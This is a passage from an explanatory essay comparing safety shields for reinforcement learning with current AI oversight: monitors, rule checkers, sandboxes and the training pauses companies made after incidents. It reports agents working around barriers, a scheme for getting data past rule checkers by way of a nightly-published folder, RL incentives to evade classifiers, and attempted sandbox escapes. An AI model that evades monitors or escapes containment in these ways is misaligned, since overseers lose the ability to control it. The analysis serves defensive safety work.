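When a car brakes fully, the car behind may not stop in time, and designers who worry about such a collision will hesitate to use full braking as a fallback. Uber relied on the operator instead.

Agents in training come closer to meeting this condition, because a company can usually stop a computing job without hurting anyone. OpenAI has built a control system that halts a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to add an off switch. But stopping an agent cannot undo what it has already done, such as sending data to another machine.

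### Enough computing time

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates that current methods can handle billions of states and predicts that real applications will need far more. Even ten interacting water tanks would need about 6 × 10²⁷ states.

Monitoring agents while they run takes additional computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger programs, which use more computation to examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

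The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The staff on call then have up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they don't, they are expected to pause the run. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. This response is fast enough to limit the damage from a long attack, but too slow to prevent a single harmful act. By contrast, Anthropic's new classifier for its security tests blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

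### An expert who is competent, attentive and fast enough

The Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. She had been looking at her phone throughout the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down.

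The Board called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and lacking adequate measures against complacency. In the months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but the company rarely looked at the recordings.

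The crash shows that an operator in the seat may not be watching, and that a company may not find this out until something goes wrong. One crash can't show how often operators lose attention, but the problem gets worse as the machine improves, because the operator has less to do. Similarly, in Saunders and colleagues' labour formula, each useful intervention takes more human labour when dangers are rare.

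Human reviewers can make mistakes even when automated monitors flag a problem for them. At Anthropic, reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on faulty training environments, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By the spring of 2026, the company was also producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one flagged.

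| Condition | How it fails | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A model that covers what can happen | A pedestrian crosses where the designers expected nobody; an agent finds an unknown software flaw | A smaller environment, such as a test track or a sandbox without internet access |
| A specification of the harm | The harm depends on permission or ownership | Written limits on scope; repairs to faulty rewards |
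| Sensors for the safety-relevant state | The software mislabels an object; an agent's written reasoning becomes misleading | Several monitors that use different signals |
| A safe action at every moment | Hard braking endangers others; nobody can recall data already sent | A pause, an alert or a handover to a person |
| Enough computing time | The model has too many states; the alert comes after the action | A short look-ahead; a quick check first and a slower one later |
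| A capable expert | The operator is distracted; a reviewer dismisses a correct warning | A second person, supervision of the overseer, a trained classifier |

### Why nobody can write the transition model of the internet

An abstraction for an agent on the open internet would have to allow everything the internet can do in response to the agent. This is difficult partly because the internet has so many possible states. A single computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2^(8,000,000,000), and the agent can reach a great many computers. But a good abstraction can leave out nearly all of this detail, just as the water tank's model leaves out energy.

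The larger difficulty is that nobody knows all the transitions. Most of the programs are private, and their owners change them without notice. Other people and agents also react to what the agent does. Undiscovered software flaws allow transitions that are missing from every description of the system, even the owner's.

An engineer could account for such flaws by assuming that any request to any machine might have any effect. That model would be correct, but the winning region would be empty, so the shield could not allow any action. If the engineer instead assumed that every machine behaves as documented, the agent could do useful work, but the shield would fail wherever a machine has a flaw.

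Samples of ordinary use don't solve this problem. If a server has answered a million ordinary requests without harm, the risk from the next ordinary request is at most about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to an agent under pressure to complete a task, which may send requests that no ordinary user would. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models gave up when they met a barrier, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways around it. The hot-water tank is much easier to model, because the largest flow through its pipes stays the same however hard the learner searches for a larger one.

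### Rules without look-ahead

Several tools check an agent's actions against rules instead of a model. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to delete a file, a rule might check whether the file is outside the project folder and, if so, ask the user whether to proceed. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or make the language model reconsider. Wang and colleagues report that the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs in coding tasks and added only milliseconds of delay.

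*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) turns existing policy documents into rules that a computer can check, groups the rules by the actions they concern, and uses them to estimate whether the agent's behaviour is safe. It caught about 90% of the violations in Chen, Kang and Li's own benchmark.

Like a shield, these tools sit between the agent and the world. They can act before a command runs, they work with an agent that someone else trained, and outsiders can read their rules. A condition written in code, as in AgentSpec, also gives the same result at the end of a long session as at the beginning, unlike the human testers of Claude Code.

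Rule checkers do not calculate backward from failures to the states that make failure unavoidable. Suppose an agent must never publish a list of customers, and a rule blocks it from uploading the list. The agent copies the list into a folder that another program publishes every night. The copy breaks no rule, and the list will then be published without further action by the agent. A shield whose model included the nightly program would allow the copy only while the agent could still delete it, and would force the deletion before the program runs. A rule checker would prevent the failure only if somebody had thought of the folder in advance and written a rule for it.

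The checker also lacks the other guarantees that come with the winning region. Two rules can conflict and leave the agent with no permitted action, though stopping is often acceptable for software. The rules may also block more than necessary.

OpenAI has tried to recover some of the look-ahead that a shield provides. After finding that steps which look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve, it built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, the test covered only failures that its staff had already seen, and the monitor estimates where a sequence is heading rather than checking every continuation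 that a model allows, as a shield does.

If a reinforcement learning agent loses reward each time a classifier blocks it, training favours unsafe actions that the classifier misses, as happened in Road Runner. When Anthropic put a classifier into its training environments, it therefore modified the version used in tests to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Penalising corrections is safe when a shield has a correct model, because the shield leaves no gaps for the agent to exploit.

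### What the companies paused and now require

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. It also paused outside tests of those models' hacking ability. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until a person could review them. After the freeze in April, every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before another training run could use it. Outside testers must now verify that the sandbox is sealed before each test, and should first have the model try to escape from it under close supervision.

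OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. In September it again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. IT之家 dates that incident to 20 September and reports an 11-day halt. UA.News dates it to 2 September but reports that training resumed on 1 October, which fits an 11-day halt only if 20 September is correct.

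While that halt was in force, the company published its first guidelines for training. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

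卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure further. A second staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. It also pauses if a newly discovered flaw undermines the argument, which is roughly what a designer would want from a shield whose model has just proved wrong. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

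In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi considers the guidelines far better than existing practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of thezvi's worries is the habit of enumerating risks. That worry is reasonable, because a list may have a safeguard for every known danger and still be incomplete. A classical shield's model may be incomplete in the same way.

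By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of isolation and a required safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Teams of the company's strongest models continually test the isolation by trying to break out. UA.News reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, announced on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

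InfoCom's December report also describes an OpenAI proposal that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. OpenAI did not specify how to enforce this. The same report mentions that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, which Anthropic described as unrelated to any incident. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves and covers what they require more than how well the requirements work.

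### The case for a coarse model

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield's model needs only the features that affect safety. An engineer may therefore be able to build a shield for an environment that nobody could model in full.

OpenAI's ban on live internet access can be read as an example, although the company does not describe it that way. The model behind it needs only two states, "contained" and "not contained", and the infrastructure blocks anything that would lead from one to the other, so nobody has to predict what the agent would do to the internet. However, the agent cannot practise on live websites. The scheme's safety also depends on the claim that no action inside the sandbox leads out of it, and both agents and outside evaluators have found exceptions to such claims. Still, engineers can test this claim and repair the faults they find, which they cannot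 do with a model of the whole internet.

A coarse model might have been enough in Tempe as well. A rule to slow down for any object moving towards the lane, whatever its label, would have needed only the object's successive positions, and the car had more than five seconds of radar readings. But such a rule would also slow the car for drifting steam and plastic bags. Uber had introduced its one-second delay because of false alarms, and a coarser rule would have caused more of them, increasing the pressure to weaken the rule.

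Defenders of shields also reply, as Alshiekh and colleagues did in 2017, that every method needs some prior knowledge. The newer substitutes for a shield need it too. According to 卜, the monitors in OpenAI's guidelines should reliably catch known types of misbehaviour, so somebody must have identified those types first. Lack of knowledge is therefore a reason to prefer another method only if that method needs less knowledge, or knowledge that is easier to get, as is sometimes the case with a human overseer.

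This reply helps a designer choose between methods, but it does not supply the missing model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* itself lists obtaining a reliable model of the world and maintaining guarantees when the world changes among the open challenges.
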